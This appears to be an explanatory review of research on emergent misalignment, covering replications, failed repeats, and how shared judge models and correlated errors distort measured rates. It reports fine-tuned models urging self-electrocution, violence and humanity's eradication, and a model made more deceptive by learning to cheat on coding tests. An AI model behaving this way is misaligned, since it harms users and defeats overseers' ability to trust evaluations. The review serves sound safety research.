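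Nobody appears to have published a many-analyst study of a safety claim. The nearest thing is a pilot exercise from late 2024 by an international network of government AI safety institutes. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* recounts that the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave one model the same maths problems, with the same style of prompt, and got different results. They traced the difference to how their programs extracted the answers and the length they allowed for answers. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists as its first finding that small differences in method can have a large impact. The exercise tested the model on maths, where the right answer is not in dispute, whereas teams testing a safety claim would also have to decide what counts as safe.

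*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined whether safety scores change when software splits a task into parts or runs a model as an agent, and it included a multiverse analysis of 384 specifications. In the main analysis, a correction to the standard errors turned 13 of 54 results from insignificant to significant, and 11 of those 13 showed lower safety. The multiverse analysis, like any other, covered only the choices on its list, which one research project had drawn up.

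## Emergent misalignment repeated by many teams

Safety research lacks a many-analyst study, but many teams have repeated one safety finding on their own models. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a language model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Later teams found it again with other training data and in other models. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because most of them reused Betley's questions and a similar judge model, and an error in either could appear in all their results.

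### The original result

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity.

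Neither of the two control copies of the model became misaligned. One was trained on secure code, and the other on flawed code that the user had requested for a security class. Training on code, even flawed code, was therefore not enough to cause misalignment.

The best-known results come from eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would wish for or what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for both alignment with human values and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The coherence threshold was there to exclude nonsense.

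The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to these eight questions 20% of the time, but only 6% of the time on another 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team had picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. A later team that uses the eight is therefore testing its model on questions where the original model did especially badly. Betley and colleagues also tested other models and found that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and an open Qwen coding model.

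*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result. The field's expectations are therefore unlikely to explain the first finding, although every later team knew what it was looking for.

### New training data, old questions

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that they found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The effect was therefore much less likely to be caused by something peculiar to GPT-4o or to code, but the team kept the original questions and judging method.

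Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated new answers to the original coding requests, and new advice in eight fields including law, car maintenance and maths, for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Training GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct advice did not. They used 44 of Betley's questions and kept GPT-4o as the judge, but gave it a stricter scale from 1 to 5 on which only 4 and 5 counted as misaligned. They also read a sample of high-scoring answers from each misaligned model and confirmed that most were malicious. That check can catch false alarms, but not harmful answers that the judge missed.

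They then searched the model's internal activity for features, which are patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

This evidence differs in kind from a score, but it is not wholly separate. Wang and colleagues selected the features by how much their activity rose on the same 44 questions, and used the same judge to measure the effect of changing them. When they ranked the features by activity on the training data instead, the toxic persona feature still came 58th out of about 2.1 million, so the choice of questions does not explain why it stood out.

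### New questions and new judges

Schreiber and Goldstein kept the insecure code as training data but changed the questions, the answer format and the judge. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the models' completions from 0 to 10. GPT-4o trained on insecure code scored about 2.4 points lower than GPT-4o trained on secure code. The original finding therefore held under all three changes.

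Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used 822 prompts that people had sent to a public chatbot site and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. In all 12 combinations of model and training data, fine-tuning had more effect on prompts that resembled the training data. They measured resemblance by the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the judge was not simply harsher on prompts close to the training data.

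Domingues and colleagues built the broadest test, with 3,202 items from existing benchmarks covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and averaged the results from two judge models. If a behaviour occurs at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, they define the shift as

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is a shift of 0.5. The average shift was 0.57 for the most affected model and above 0.19 for five others. Models fine-tuned on the same prompts with harmless answers showed almost no shift.

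*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) changed much less. It reproduced the effect in one Qwen model using Turner's financial advice data, the eight original questions and the original thresholds. The table compares the main repeats.

| Repeat | Training data | Models | Questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | New | Mostly new | Inherited | Inherited |
| Wang and colleagues | New | GPT-4o and a new reasoning model | Inherited | Same model, new scale |
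| Schreiber and Goldstein | Inherited code, plus medical advice | GPT-4o and 12 open models | New | New |
| Rao and colleagues | Inherited | Inherited | Inherited | Smaller GPT-4o, old thresholds |
| Li and colleagues | Mostly inherited | Several families | New | New |
| Domingues and colleagues | 13 datasets, including insecure code | Eight open models | New | New, old thresholds |

Many smaller studies resemble the first row. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), for example, uses the original judge prompts word for word.

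### Failed and weaker repeats

Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code had a consistent effect in only two of their 12 open models. Three more showed the effect under one random seed but not the other. The paper also cites Chua and colleagues (2025), who found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on medical advice. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 open models became misaligned, although their test questions are about safety and harm and so are closer to that training.

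Both consistent cases had over 200 billion parameters, although a third model of that size showed the effect under only one seed. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size, but none of their models had more than 70 billion parameters, so the two findings are compatible. Their newest model, Qwen3.8-27B, shifted by only 0.001 on average. They suspect that their fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched, in which case the null result is weak evidence about other methods.

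Other training data can also suppress the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on Turner's datasets together with ordinary conversations. Only one became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. Wang and colleagues also found that a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned.

Rao and colleagues concluded that the evidence is "less robust than previously claimed". Their main reason was that a misaligned model had seemed to recover after a few good examples and then resist further bad training, but most of this effect disappeared once the good and bad answers had similar lengths. This is a serious problem for claims about recovery, but a smaller one for the original finding, which they reproduced.

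These failures limit the claim but do not refute it. Training on narrow harmful data makes some models broadly misaligned, and whether it does depends on the model, the data and what else the model learns at the same time.

### How a shared judge distorts the rate

Suppose that a share p of a model's answers is truly misaligned. If the judge flags a share h of the misaligned answers and a share f of the acceptable ones, the measured rate is

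hp + f(1 − p)

Now compare a fine-tuned model, with true rate p₁, to a control with true rate p₀. The difference between their measured rates is

(h − f)(p₁ − p₀)

If the judge is equally accurate on both models, its false alarms no longer create a difference where none exists. The measured difference also has the right sign, as long as the judge flags bad answers more often than good ones. But the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by h − f, so every team that uses the same judge on similar answers makes roughly the same error, even if its training data is new.

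Human grading can help estimate how much a judge's errors shrink a measured difference. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a related effect in which harmful examples in the prompt, not fine-tuning, make a model misaligned. People graded 320 answers without knowing which condition each came from. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had flagged 85% of the answers they considered misaligned and 1% of the others. At those rates, a true difference of 20 percentage points would appear as about 17. With a hypothetical judge that flags 60% and 5%, it would appear as 11.

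The original instrument did less well when tested. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers with different judge models and small changes in how the thresholds treated borderline scores, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also noticed that several teams' judge prompts contained the phrase "I am worried it might be harmful", which could push all their scores in the same direction.

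Sometimes the judge's errors do not cancel out. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a January 2026 LessWrong post by Hao and Andrews, describes training a small Qwen model on ordinary datasets and reading the answers that the standard judge flagged. A model trained on fiction told stories, models trained on database queries or structured data replied in those formats, and another didn't understand electrical sockets. Fine-tuning had made false alarms more common, so comparing these models with the original model would exaggerate how much misalignment the training caused. Comparing them with a control trained on harmless data in the same format, like Betley's secure code, largely avoids this problem.

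Training on harmless data can also produce high rates of misaligned answers. Gupta and colleagues trained one Llama model on unpopular artistic tastes and another on toilet humour, and classed 5.9% of the first model's coherent answers and 4.5% of the second's as misaligned. They treat these figures as a baseline for judging other results, whereas Domingues and colleagues list the earlier experiments with such data as further cases of emergent misalignment. The rates alone don't show which view is right. Either way, the 6% on Betley's pre-registered questions is hard to interpret without the secure-code control.

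### Do different judges make different mistakes?

Adding a judge from another company helps only if its mistakes are different. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
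|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of the agreement may have innocent causes, such as a wrong option that tempts people as well as models, or a mistake in the answer key that causes several good models to be marked wrong on the same question.

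Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the fact that accurate models agree on many right answers. Their measure, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the questions and both will choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they will agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is about 0.42. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

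Goel and colleagues asked nine judge models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because the more accurate models also resembled the judges more, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes.

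Majority votes have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

These studies used questions with a correct answer, so they do not measure how often judges make the same mistakes about harm. They still give reason for concern about the original study and OpenAI's repeat, in which GPT-4o graded fine-tuned versions of itself. A judge may overlook subtly dangerous medical advice because it has the same gap in knowledge as the model that wrote the advice.

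Li and colleagues compared model judges with people more directly. GPT-5.4's harmfulness scores had a correlation of 0.60 with human scores on a sample of 200 answers. On another 1,000 answers, its scores had the same average correlation with those of two judges from Anthropic and Google. If the judges shared many errors that people did not make, they should have agreed more closely with one another than with people. This is mildly reassuring, but a correlation of 0.60 still allows plenty of disagreement about individual answers.

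### Does it exist, and how strong is it?

In a comment on Hao and Andrews's post, a member of Betley's team separated these two questions. Researchers can show that the effect exists by finding answers that are plainly malicious and unrelated to the training data, and it matters little whether they report a rate of 5% or 15%. To claim that one model is more affected than another, they must make sure the difference does not come from answers that merely imitate the training data.

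The evidence that emergent misalignment exists is now largely independent of the original evaluation. The effect has appeared with new questions, new training data and judges from several companies, usually in comparison with a model trained on harmless answers. Some errors could still affect all these studies, for example if models recognise the questions as tests, but it is hard to see how that would make the harmful and harmless versions of one model differ.

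The size of the effect depends much more on how researchers measure it. Li and colleagues rewrote training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing the content. When they tested the models with the original questions, misalignment rates fell by an average of 52.5%. Wang and colleagues found less misalignment after training on code than on advice, but warn that code-trained models often answer with code, which their judge does not count as misaligned. A ranking of training datasets by how much misalignment they cause may therefore partly reflect the format of the data.

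Domingues and colleagues tested how well the eight original questions stand in for a broader test. Across their 104 fine-tuned models, the rate on the eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the average shift on their own items. The same judges scored both, which may have raised the correlation, but the short test seems to separate strong effects from weak ones. It is worse at detecting particular problems. After training on insecure code, the models' average rate on the eight questions was 0.00, yet discrimination had shifted by 0.18. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates on the eight questions, their largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28.

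Even the broader tests do not show how often a fine-tuned model would harm ordinary users. Li and colleagues used real prompts, but only those that had drawn a harmful answer from a model instructed to be evil. Liu and colleagues had people grade answers blind, but they studied misalignment caused by examples in a prompt rather than by fine-tuning. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would require an unfiltered sample of real requests, a control model trained on harmless answers, and human graders who do not know which model wrote each answer.
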